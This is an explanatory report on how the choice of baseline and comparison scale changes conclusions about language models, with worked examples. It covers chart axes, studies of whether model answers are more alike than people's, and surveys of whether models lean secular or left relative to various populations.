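# How the choice of baseline and scale changes conclusions about AI diversity, bias, capability and risk

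## What a baseline and a comparison scale do to a conclusion

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. People claim that these models all give the same answers, that they have a political bias, that they outperform humans, or that they could help an amateur make a weapon. Each claim is a comparison, even if its author mentions only one side. A model is biased relative to some centre, and it may outperform some humans but not others. The baseline is what the model is compared with, such as other models, a group of people, an ordinary web search or random guessing.

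Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to give several systems the same test, usually scored as a number. To compare two scores, someone has to choose a comparison scale, which is the unit (such as points, percentiles or months of progress) and the range used to state or draw the difference. A change of baseline or scale can cause a reversal, in which the conclusion changes direction although every measurement stays the same. Seven disputes about AI depend on these choices: whether models' answers are more alike than people's, whether models lean left or secular, whether they make the same mistakes, whether they forecast as well as the best humans, how wide the human range of ability is, how far apart the leading models are, and how much danger a model adds.

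The problem predates language models. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* treats any measure of health inequality as a comparison with a reference group. It presents four choices as fundamental to an interpretable measure, including the reference point and the scale.

### Five models and one questionnaire

Suppose five language models fill in a questionnaire that places opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and they score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68. Suppose also that people's scores on the same questionnaire have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

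The models' mean, or average, score is 64. Spread is how much the members of a group differ from one another. One measure of it is the standard deviation, which shows how far members typically lie from their group's mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The models' scores lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points from 64, so the squared distances average 8 and the standard deviation is 2.83 points. The range, from the lowest score to the highest, is a cruder measure of spread, and here it is 8 points.

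A standard score, or z-score, is a score's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. The five models' z-scores run from -1.41 to 1.41 when calculated with the models' own mean and standard deviation. About 84% of a large group with a bell-shaped distribution would fall in that range, so the models look varied. But their full range of 8 points is 0.4 human standard deviations, so they look nearly identical on that scale.

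These two readings do not deserve equal weight. Any five evenly spaced scores run from 1.41 below their mean to 1.41 above it when measured in units of their own standard deviation. This is true of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and also of five scores spaced a hundredth of a point apart. The figure can help a reader see which model is furthest from the rest, but not whether the group is varied. The reader needs a unit from outside the group to judge that.

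All five models score above the human mean of 50, and their average is 14 points, or 0.7 human standard deviations, above it. A group's lean is the distance between its average and a chosen centre. With the human mean as the centre, the models look biased.

Yet each model's score would also be ordinary for a person. A score's percentile is the share of a group that falls below it. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of notes on test theory, also counts half of those who tie. In its example of 52 test-takers, 35 score below 31 and three score exactly 31, which puts a score of 31 at about the 70th percentile (36.5 out of 52). If human scores on the invented questionnaire follow a normal distribution, the five models fall between about the 69th and 82nd percentiles. Roughly three in ten people would then hold a more extreme view in the same direction than the lowest-scoring model, and nearly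 two in ten would hold a more extreme one than the highest-scoring model.

The lean disappears when the baseline is a second human population with a mean of 64 and the same standard deviation. The table gives each model's position on all of these scales.

| Score | Own standard deviations from the models' mean | Human standard deviations from a human mean of 50 | Percentile, human mean 50 | Percentile, human mean 64 |
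|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.41 | +0.5 | 69 | 42 |
| 62 | −0.71 | +0.6 | 73 | 46 |
| 64 | 0 | +0.7 | 76 | 50 |
| 66 | +0.71 | +0.8 | 79 | 54 |
| 68 | +1.41 | +0.9 | 82 | 58 |

The finding about spread is the same with the second population, because the models still cover only 0.4 human standard deviations. With a population mean of 70, however, the models would lean 6 points the other way.

The percentiles depend on the full distribution of human scores, which a mean and a standard deviation do not determine. Suppose half of all people score 30 and the other half score 70. The mean is still 50 and the standard deviation still 20, so the lean and the relative spread are unchanged. But all five models are now at the 50th percentile, between the two groups, and they look like moderate members of the higher-scoring group.

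The same models can be nearly identical, biased and individually ordinary, because each description rests on a different comparison. "Nearly identical" means that the models differ little from one another compared with how much people differ. "Biased" describes where the models' average lies. "Ordinary" means that, for each model taken singly, plenty of people hold views at least as far out. Two people who cite different descriptions do not disagree about the data, and may not disagree at all. They would disagree if one said that the models lean relative to the first population and the other denied it.

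### The same scores on two charts

A chart also sets a comparison scale, usually with no reason given. If the five scores are drawn as bars on an axis from 55 to 70, the shortest bar rises 5 points above the bottom edge and the tallest 13. The top model's bar is then 2.6 times as tall as the bottom model's, although its score is only 13% higher. A reader would naturally conclude that the models differ a lot, and could not see that they all lean the same way, because the human mean of 50 is off the chart.

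On an axis from 0 to 100, the same bars look almost level. The gap between the lowest and highest takes up 8% of the chart's height, down from 53%. The chart has room for a line at the human mean, and every bar is above it. A reader would now naturally conclude that the models are similar and all lean the same way.

In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) showed 40 people bar and line charts whose vertical axis began at 0, 25 or 50%, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Ratings rose as the axis started higher, with an average increase of 0.36 points between 0 and 25% alone. Bars and lines gave similar results, although many design guides permit a cut axis for line charts and forbid it for bars. In a second experiment, giving bars a visible break or a faded bottom edge to alert readers to the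 cut axis did not significantly lower the ratings.

To test whether people were ignoring the numbers on the axis, Correll and colleagues had 25 further participants type in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. Participants judged the size of the change no less accurately when the axis started higher, but they still rated it as more severe. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, likewise found that cutting the axis did not affect how well people judged the difference between the lengths of two bars. So the designer's choice of axis can shape a reader's impression even when the reader takes the right numbers from the chart.

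The axis also affects how large a single value seems, which matters for lean as well as spread. *Magnitude Judgements Are Influenced by the Relative Positions of Data Points* (2024) reports two experiments, with 300 participants in total, in which people judged values to be larger when they were closer to the high end of the axis, even when that end was at the bottom of the chart. A score of 68 is 87% of the way up an axis from 55 to 70 but 68% of the way up one from 0 to 100, so it would probably look like a more extreme opinion on the narrower axis.

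*Choice of y-axis can mislead readers* redraws a chart from the German daily Die Welt that shows the share of newly registered cars with diesel engines. The published y-axis began at 40%, and the fitted line made it look as if diesel cars would soon disappear. When the axis starts at zero, the decline is still clear but much less steep.

Showing the full axis can also mislead readers. In *Graph Construction* (Witt, 2019), students judged whether graphs of simulated test scores showed no effect, a small one, a medium one or a big one. Half of the graphs showed a medium or big effect by the usual convention in psychology, which counts a difference of 0.8 standard deviations as big. When the axis ran from 0 to 100, the students judged 86% of the effects to be absent or small. When the axis was cut as close to the data as possible, they called the effect big on 49% of the trials that contained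 an effect. They did best when the axis covered between one and two standard deviations, and Witt recommends about 1.5.

Applying that advice to the five models still requires choosing a baseline. One and a half human standard deviations make an axis 30 points long, say from 42 to 72, which includes the human mean and all five models, with the models taking up about a quarter of the height. One and a half of the models' own standard deviations make an axis of just over 4 points, which is too short to contain the data. Witt limits the advice to fields in which the standard deviation is known and helps people interpret an effect. Correll and colleagues reject the division of charts into honest and dishonest ones, arguing that the data alone don't settle how important a difference should look. The designer has to decide, and in a chart of AI models that means deciding which differences matter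 and to whom.

### Five choices behind a comparison

Anyone who compares models with people makes five choices, often without mentioning them: which people to compare against, whether to use one person or many, what result to expect from chance alone, which unit to use, and what date the baseline should come from.

A baseline's reference population is the set of people or models it comes from. School testing has long allowed for more than one. A glossary from the University of Minnesota distinguishes ranks within a nationally representative sample from local norms, which compare a score with those of a specific, limited population that the test user cares about. The same answers can rank a pupil high in one population and low in the other. The choice of population affects how far apart the models appear to be, as well as which way they appear to lean. If the five models were compared with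 the members of a small political party whose scores had a standard deviation of 4, they would span two human standard deviations and would no longer look nearly identical.

Researchers must also choose whether to compare models with a population's average, its best members or its whole distribution. Nobody is best on an opinion scale, but if the invented scale measured skill, all five models would beat the average person, and nearly one person in five would beat the best model. A headline that the models are "better than humans" would be wrong about that large minority.

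The number of people or models on each side of a comparison matters because some properties belong only to groups. Inspecting one model at a time could not reveal that the five are alike. Two of the models picked at random differ by 4 points on average, while two people from the first population differ by about 23 if scores follow the bell curve. Duke University describes a real result like this, in which single models might outperform single people on creativity, but the models' responses as a whole were much more similar to each other than people's were. This similarity may hardly matter to someone who consults one model, but it matters a good deal to someone who consults five hoping for five independent opinions.

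Whether chance could explain a result is judged against a null comparison, the result one would expect if the claimed effect were absent. Different claims need different null comparisons. If the claim is that the models are more alike than people, the null comparison is five people picked at random. Their scores would span about 47 points on average and would fall within 8 points of each other, as the models' scores do, only about once in 700 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the models' closeness. If the claim is that the models differ from one another at all, the null comparison is one model answering the questionnaire five times. Suppose its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. Five runs would then span about 7 points on average, so a range of 8 across five different models would be hardly any evidence that they differ.

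The lean is harder to interpret. If each model were equally likely to land on either side of the human mean, independently of the others, the chance of all five landing above it would be one in 32. But developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the five models may amount to far fewer than five independent cases. If all five always landed on the same side, the chance would be one in two.

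The choice of unit doesn't affect which of two scores is higher, because points, human standard deviations and percentiles all put the same scores in the same order. But it can change which of two differences is larger. If one model moves from 50 to 60 between versions and another moves from 80 to 92, the second has gained more in points, by 12 to 10. In percentiles of the first human population, the model that started at 50 has gained about 19 and the one that started at 80 about 5, because so few people score that high. Equal steps in rank are not equal steps in score, which is also why averages of percentile ranks mean little, as *Norms and Standardized Scores* warns.

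*Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* explains a problem well known in public health. When a disease becomes rarer in every group, the absolute gap between groups and the ratio between them can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the rate falls from 20 cases per thousand to 12 in a poorer group and from 10 to 5 in a richer one. The gap shrinks from 10 cases per thousand to 7, but the ratio grows from 2 to 2.4. Both figures are correct, so anyone who publishes only one largely decides whether readers think inequality is falling.

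Baselines also go out of date. If the human mean of 50 came from a survey ten years ago and people today average 58, the models' lean falls from 14 points to 6 with no change in any model. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, sets rules for norms, the scores of a group that serves as a baseline. In the wording that *Norms and Standardized Scores* reproduces, norms "should refer to clearly described populations", and a report on them should give the sampling procedures, participation rates and dates of testing. AI evaluation has had much less time to develop such rules. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, invited comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests of language models, and its *Towards Best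 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

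## Do language models answer more alike than people do?

Many people now ask chatbots for slogans, stories and explanations. If the few models behind those chatbots keep giving the same answers, the range of what people write and read could narrow, and switching models would not help much. How far it would narrow depends on how varied people's own answers would have been. The best-known study collected no answers from people. Studies that did collect them found that models' answers are more alike than people's, but the size of the gap depends on whether one model is compared with one person or with a group of people.

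### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

A million answers are too many for people to read and compare, so researchers usually measure similarity with text embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get arrows pointing in similar directions.

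Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. For two lists a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. Two arrows that point the same way score 1.

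To describe a whole set of answers, researchers average the cosine over every pair, which means 1,225 pairs for fifty answers but only three for three answers. A cosine of 0.8 means that two texts' arrows are about 37 degrees apart, not that the texts share 80% of their content. The formula doesn't show whether 37 degrees is close for two answers to the same question. The average also covers only wording and ideas. Researchers use other measures for how widely models' values vary and whether models make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts.

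### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered a public collection of chatbot conversations down to 26,070 requests that allow many good answers. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. Models pick each word partly at random, and the team chose settings that leave plenty of randomness, so the 50 answers could differ. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers was above 0.8.

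Answers from different models were nearly as close, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and GPT-4o, from the United States, reached 0.81. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, although models from one developer may well share much of their training. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS named the paper one of its four best of 2025.

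The paper charts 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. Each metaphor's embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so the team used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points vary most, and plotted the first two. They describe the result as "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

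Jiang and colleagues give one baseline for their 0.8 threshold. They paired answers at random from the whole pool, usually from different prompts, and every pair scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They also asked 86 people whether the prompts were open-ended, and a majority of the raters agreed for 89% of them. But in 19% of the ratings people thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers, and in only 35% did they think there were more than 20. Models can be expected to give similar answers when a prompt has only one or two reasonable ones. The team also collected 31,250 human judgements of the models' answers, but they did not ask anyone to answer the prompts.

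### How similar are two different ideas?

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford published *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a re-analysis of 43 models' answers, which the original team had shared. They first repeated the comparison between answers to unrelated prompts and got a median similarity of about 0.11. Against that baseline, 0.8 is at the 99.95th percentile. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the baseline includes pairs such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers who keep to the same topic would score higher than that, however different their ideas.

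The re-analysis therefore used a stricter null comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, the group used an algorithm to sort the embeddings for 50 prompts into clusters, then compared answers from different clusters. This method uses the same embeddings to find the ideas and to measure their similarity, so the group also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 100 answers to each of 15 prompts by core idea, using only the text. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.723 with the clustering algorithm and 0.703 with the language model.

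Two answers with nothing in common but the question have a similarity score of about 0.7. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% scored above 0.8 when the language model's labels were used to identify them, and 32% did when the clusters were used. In the original paper, 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8, even with min-p, a method of choosing words that its inventors proposed for making text more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real effect remains, since the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

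That ratio is rough because the 61.2% describes repeated answers from one model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. The unit is also unclear. The original text describes the figure as a share of response pairs, but the chart beside it appears to show the share of prompts at each level of average similarity, and those two shares could differ.

A larger problem is that the surviving effect, though evidence that models repeat ideas, can't show that they repeat them more than people do. The stricter baseline leaves out every pair of answers that share an idea. Any ordinary set of answers, including one written by people, contains some such pairs, so people's answers would probably exceed this baseline too.

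Another of the original measurements also lacks a human baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models on average. They compared this with the one model they would expect if every model had a style entirely its own. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

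The original paper had already acknowledged that some convergence among models is statistically expected, and that embeddings may miss part of the variation in creative writing. The re-analysis acknowledges that its 0.7 could include a style shared by all models, because models wrote every answer it compared. Style alone seems to add almost nothing when the topics differ. Pairs of answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Without human answers, we can't tell whether style adds something when the topic is the same.

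### One river

For the chart of metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 9,000 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on time and eleven other topics. The first two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so a two-dimensional chart leaves out most of the variation among the answers. Accounting for 90% took between 60 and 110 directions. Three clustering methods found between 4 and 41 groups per topic in their main settings, never two, though the count depends heavily on the method.

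Claude Fable 5 also labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the answers, "sculptor" in 18.4%, "pickpocket" in 16.4% and "weaver" in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used "river". Among the answers from the original team's 43 models, 90.2% used "river" and 3.3% used weaving.

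The re-analysis summarises such shares as an effective number of metaphors, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each metaphor's share. Two equally common metaphors give exactly 2, but a 90% to 10% split gives only 1.38. The 617 single-metaphor answers had an effective number of 1.86. The original description was wrong about the two clusters, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied than answers split between two.

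Time is an extreme case, though. It was the least varied of the twelve topics when the group compared each model's answers with one another, and the third least varied when they pooled all the models. The river is also one of the oldest human images of time, going back at least to Heraclitus, and the chart doesn't show how many people would write about one. If four in five would, the models accurately reflect how people write, but if only one in five would, the models have greatly narrowed the range.

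The shape of the distribution also affects which remedies might work. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one setting's failure does not rule out others, and that min-p showed no gain in diversity even in its inventors' own tests with human judges. Since rarer metaphors already appear under the plain prompt, a better prompt might produce them more often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and all five spread the embeddings out. The poet prompt more than tripled one measure of how many directions the answers occupied, from 13.8 to 44.8.

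The ideas changed less. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change, and the number of answers that could not be classified doubled. Diversity measured by embeddings can therefore triple while the number of distinct ideas rises little or not at all. This is a reason to be cautious about every cosine figure, including those that suggest sameness.

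### Studies that measured people

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with answers that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant, an open project that gathered conversations for training chatbots. They used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers. They generated 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 models whose weights are free to download, for a total of 448,500 answers.

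Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657. The gap between models and people is 0.200 if the models' answers come from the same model and 0.093 if they come from different models. The table shows these figures alongside those from the re-analysis. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embedding model, but the two studies used different prompts, and one reports medians while the other reports means.

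| Two answers compared | Cosine similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, both by models | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, both by models | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |

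On these figures, two people's answers differ more than two models' answers do, even when the models express different ideas. A style shared by all models would produce that pattern, but so might differences in prompts, language or length. Telling these explanations apart would require labeling the ideas in human and model answers to the same prompts.

The larger gap, 0.200, compares one model answering 50 times with several people answering once each. The human equivalent would be one person answering the same question repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers, and nobody can run that experiment. Such a person might be as repetitive as a model, or more so, so the 0.200 gap is not evidence that a model is more repetitive than a person.

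Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because, they argue, most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model, so a model that varies less than a crowd can narrow the thinking of everyone who relies on it. This is a good reason if the question is what happens when a society replaces many human sources with one model. Two users who asked that model the same question would get answers with a similarity of 0.857, while answers from two human advisers would have a similarity of 0.657.

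The argument is weaker if people use several models. If users split evenly among five models, two users with the same question would use the same model one time in five, and the expected similarity of their answers would be 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.750, or 0.771. The gap with people would be 0.114, much closer to the smaller gap than the larger one. Real users also phrase their questions differently and ask them in different conversations, which should make their answers less alike than 50 runs of one fixed prompt. The larger gap also doesn't describe what one user sees, because a model can avoid repeating ideas it has already offered in a conversation.

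The right figure for judging whether models as a group are more alike than people as a group is 0.093. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 had more similar answers than two people did. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, which often wrote gibberish in languages other than English, and incoherent text scores as varied.

The within-model gap, the larger of the two, has been tested more thoroughly than the between-model gap. Davey and colleagues repeated the within-model comparison with two other embedding models, and once without embeddings by counting shared four-character sequences. Each time, people's answers were less alike than answers from the same model in all 13 languages. Because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, the group also cut every answer to 500 characters, which changed the gap in shared sequences only from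 0.141 to 0.138. This control is crude, since it compares the openings of long model answers with human answers that are mostly complete. The between-model gap was measured with only one embedding model and without a control for length.

Basque was the only language in which two people's answers were more alike than two models' answers, and the difference was statistically significant. Answers from a single model were still more alike than people's in Basque, but the gap was 0.076, the smallest of any language. The largest was 0.270, in Russian.

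One explanation is that the models are bad at Basque. It is one of the three languages in the study that they translate into worst, and across the study the gap was larger where a model translated better. Errors could be making the models' Basque answers look varied, although the link between translation skill and similar answers remained when the group excluded cases where models often failed to answer in the right language. Another possible explanation is that the 30 Basque prompts invited narrower answers, since volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language. Basque is the only one of the 13 languages with few written resources, and ten of the 13 are European, so there is little evidence on whether other small languages would show the same pattern.

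### Original one at a time, similar as a group

In standard tests of creative thinking, psychologists ask people for unusual uses of an everyday object, or for words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. They usually score each person separately. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people both individually and as groups. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. As Duke University described, individual models matched or beat people on originality, but models as a group varied less than people did.

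Language models can each score as more original than most people and still all give the same answer. Suppose a test asks for uses of a brick and gives higher scores to answers that few people give. One person in a hundred suggests painting a tiny mural on it. If ten models all suggest the mural, each scores as more original than nearly everyone who took the test, but the ten models have produced only one idea between them. This can happen because originality is measured against people's answers, while variety is measured by comparing the models with one another.

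Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their collected work less diverse. An editor who receives a thousand submissions has more reason to care about their variety than about the originality of any one of them.

### Older models and web search as baselines

Variety can also mean the range of facts and claims in a set of answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, wording the request 200 ways for each topic. A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a second program grouped claims that imply each other. They then calculated the effective number of claims per topic, using the same formula that the re-analysis later used for metaphors. Doubling the number of equally common claims doubles this effective number.

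A sample from a varied source misses more of the source's variety than an equally large sample from a repetitive one. The team therefore borrowed a method from ecologists, who face the same problem when counting species. They estimated how complete each sample was and cut the more complete ones down to match the least complete.

Newer models were more varied than their predecessors in every family except Qwen, as measured by the effective number of claims. The largest increases came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. All the models were still less varied than the web. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models and could not be brought to the same level of completeness.

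The typical model was much further behind, with an effective count of about 940 claims when answering from memory, less than a third of the web's. Giving the same models search results raised that count by about 660. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same material more consistently.

Wright and colleagues report both comparisons, and the same measurements look hopeful against last year's models and worrying against a page of search results. Like the 0.200 gap, the web comparison is hard to interpret because it sets one model against dozens of separate authors. A fairer test of models as a group would pool the claims of several. But anyone who now asks a chatbot what they used to look up really is replacing many authors with one model, at least if they used to read beyond the first result. The web comparison may still overstate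 their loss, since few people open 40 pages and false claims count as much as true ones.

In the re-analysis of the Hivemind paper, newer models repeated themselves about as much as the original ones had, with an average similarity of 0.805 within a model. This can be consistent with the rise in diversity over time, because the two studies measured different things. The re-analysis repeated one request for a short metaphor many times, while the study that found the rise collected factual claims from long answers to 200 different requests. Models could easily have become more varied in their factual claims without becoming more varied in their metaphors.

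An average can also hide whose knowledge the models' claims reflect. Wright and colleagues matched claims about local people and events in eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims represented the English articles significantly better than the local-language ones for five of the countries, and the reverse was true for none.

### Base models and tuned models

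Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. The base model has learned from the writing of many people, so the second stage is an obvious possible cause of any loss of variety.

Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human preferences reduced the diversity of its output compared with training on example answers alone. West and Potts (2025) reported that base models did better than tuned ones at randomness and creativity, and Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) reported that tuning reduces the diversity of models' concepts.

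The human ratings in the Hivemind paper suggest how this could happen. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that they often disagreed. Reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during tuning, tracked human ratings less well when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning will train the chatbot to drop the other. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not test whether it caused the similarity in answers, and it leaves base models to future work.

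Davey and colleagues noticed that two of their five model families, OLMo 2 and Mistral, gave more varied answers, and they speculate that developers had steered these less heavily. The families differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that steering reduces variety. A fair comparison would also need to hold answer quality constant, because base models often stray from the question, and rambling answers lower the cosine similarity just as the small models' gibberish did.

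### Finding answers that people wrote

The obvious next step is to give a few hundred people the Hivemind prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with three prompts and paid online participants. They suspected that AI had written most of the answers and left them out of the results. If half of a supposedly human sample comes from chatbots, about a quarter of the pairs consist of two AI answers.

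Contamination of this kind would probably make people look more alike than they are, hiding part of the gap between people and models. It may also have affected the 0.657 figure, because the OpenAssistant volunteers wrote their answers after ChatGPT was in wide use. The web pages in the search comparison are even more exposed to contamination, because Wright and colleagues collected them in January 2026 for a revised version of their paper. If AI text has made the web more uniform, their 18.7% understates how much more varied it was before.

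Attention checks and records of how each participant typed an answer could keep out some of the AI text. Answers from before late 2022 would avoid most of it, but they exist only for questions asked at the time. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that people's own writing has shifted since ChatGPT became popular, so even new answers written without AI may differ from older ones. A sample from 2026 would show how models compare with people who have spent years reading AI text, but researchers would need a baseline from before the models arrived to measure how much variety has been lost.

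## Do language models lean left or secular, and relative to whom?

Chatbots could all give similar answers, as they do in wording and ideas, and still be close to the middle of public opinion. Researchers who report that models lean secular or left have compared them with very different reference points, including a text labelled "balanced", the midpoint of an online quiz, the members of a parliament and the supporters of two parties. The lean is in the same direction in most of these comparisons, but it disappeared in one study when the questions changed, and reversed in another when the person asking claimed to be a conservative.

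### People and models on two axes of values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the values in 21 models' answers with the values that 15,000 people preferred in a chatbot's answers. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to match each country's adult population on age, gender, education and region.

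The political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived the study's two axes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One axis runs from traditional values (such as religion, family, authority and national pride) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values (such as tolerance and a say in public decisions).

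The team chose 60 everyday requests, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." About 70% of them concerned the two axes above. For each request, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write several short answers, then picked three by hand, one for each end of an axis and one that was balanced. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and, for each, chose a favourite from these three answers and Llama's ordinary one.

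Each person is a dot on the chart, placed on each axis at the average of their choices. A secular or self-expression choice counts as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. The models answered the same requests in their own words. An answer scored 1 if OpenAI's GPT-4o judged it more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen, and 0 if it judged it less so. Zhang and colleagues averaged these scores over all the requests and repeated the process 20 times per model. Nearly all the models' English scores fell in the secular, self-expression quarter of the chart, while people's scores surrounded the centre.

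Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. That figure is the share of people who were at least as secular and at least as self-expressive as the lowest model score on each axis. It doesn't measure how often people liked what the models wrote, and a person more secular than every model can count as a match. Because the calculation uses only the lowest scores, adding more models could raise the figure but never lower it.

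### Choosing an answer and writing one

People chose among prepared answers, while models wrote their own. The survey has some evidence of what people think of a model's own writing, but the main chart leaves it out. Participants picked Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

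Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to drop these choices. The ordinary answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so one end of the axis often had two of the four options. But the resulting chart of American preferences excludes most of the choices Americans made. People may have liked the ordinary answer for its clarity rather than its values, so its popularity doesn't prove that they share the models' lean. Restoring these choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular, so the models' lean relative to people would shrink only on the self-expression axis.

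People and models were also scored differently. A person who always picks the balanced answer scores 0.5, but a model whose every answer is very slightly more secular than balanced scores 1. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a model could get 0.5 on a request only if the judge contradicted itself with equal confidence. This scoring exaggerates how far the models are from the centre but doesn't change which side they are on. Random mistakes by the judge would have the opposite effect, pulling lopsided scores towards the middle. On answers the team labelled by hand, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional axis and 88% to 91% on the survival axis, depending on the language.

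A fairer test would have models choose from the same options as people, or have people write answers too. In a pilot study, about 200 people per country wrote answers to four requests, but the team used those answers to decide which values to study, not to place people on the chart.

### How much of the human spread is noise?

A score based on a few choices varies more by chance than a score based on many. If the requests were split equally between the two axes, each person saw about seven per axis, while each model answered about 21. After the ordinary answers are removed, the typical American has fewer than three choices left per axis.

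This report's own calculation of the size of this effect assumes that nobody has any real preference and everyone picks at random from the three prepared answers. The standard deviation is then 0.41 for one choice, 0.25 for the average of 2.7 choices (the American figure), 0.15 for the average of seven, and 0.09 for the average of 21 (the models' figure). Noise alone would therefore make the American cloud nearly three times as wide as a model's in each direction. The models' noise is probably even smaller than 0.09, because every run used the same requests, while each person got a different selection.

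With exactly three scored choices, 37% of people choosing at random would appear to lean traditional, 37% would appear to lean secular, and 26% would score as balanced. About 14% would land inside each quarter of the chart. If the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5 on both axes, 40% of them would count as matching the models, close to the published 41%.

People surely don't choose at random. In the pilot, the two axes stood out as ones where individual preferences differed. Noise would also be lower if people usually preferred the balanced answer. Picking it 60% of the time and each end 20% would give a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.25. But the survey would show people's scores centred on "balanced", with some in every quadrant, whether people disagreed deeply or hardly cared. Checking whether two halves of each person's choices agree would help distinguish these cases, as would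 scoring each model on three randomly chosen requests.

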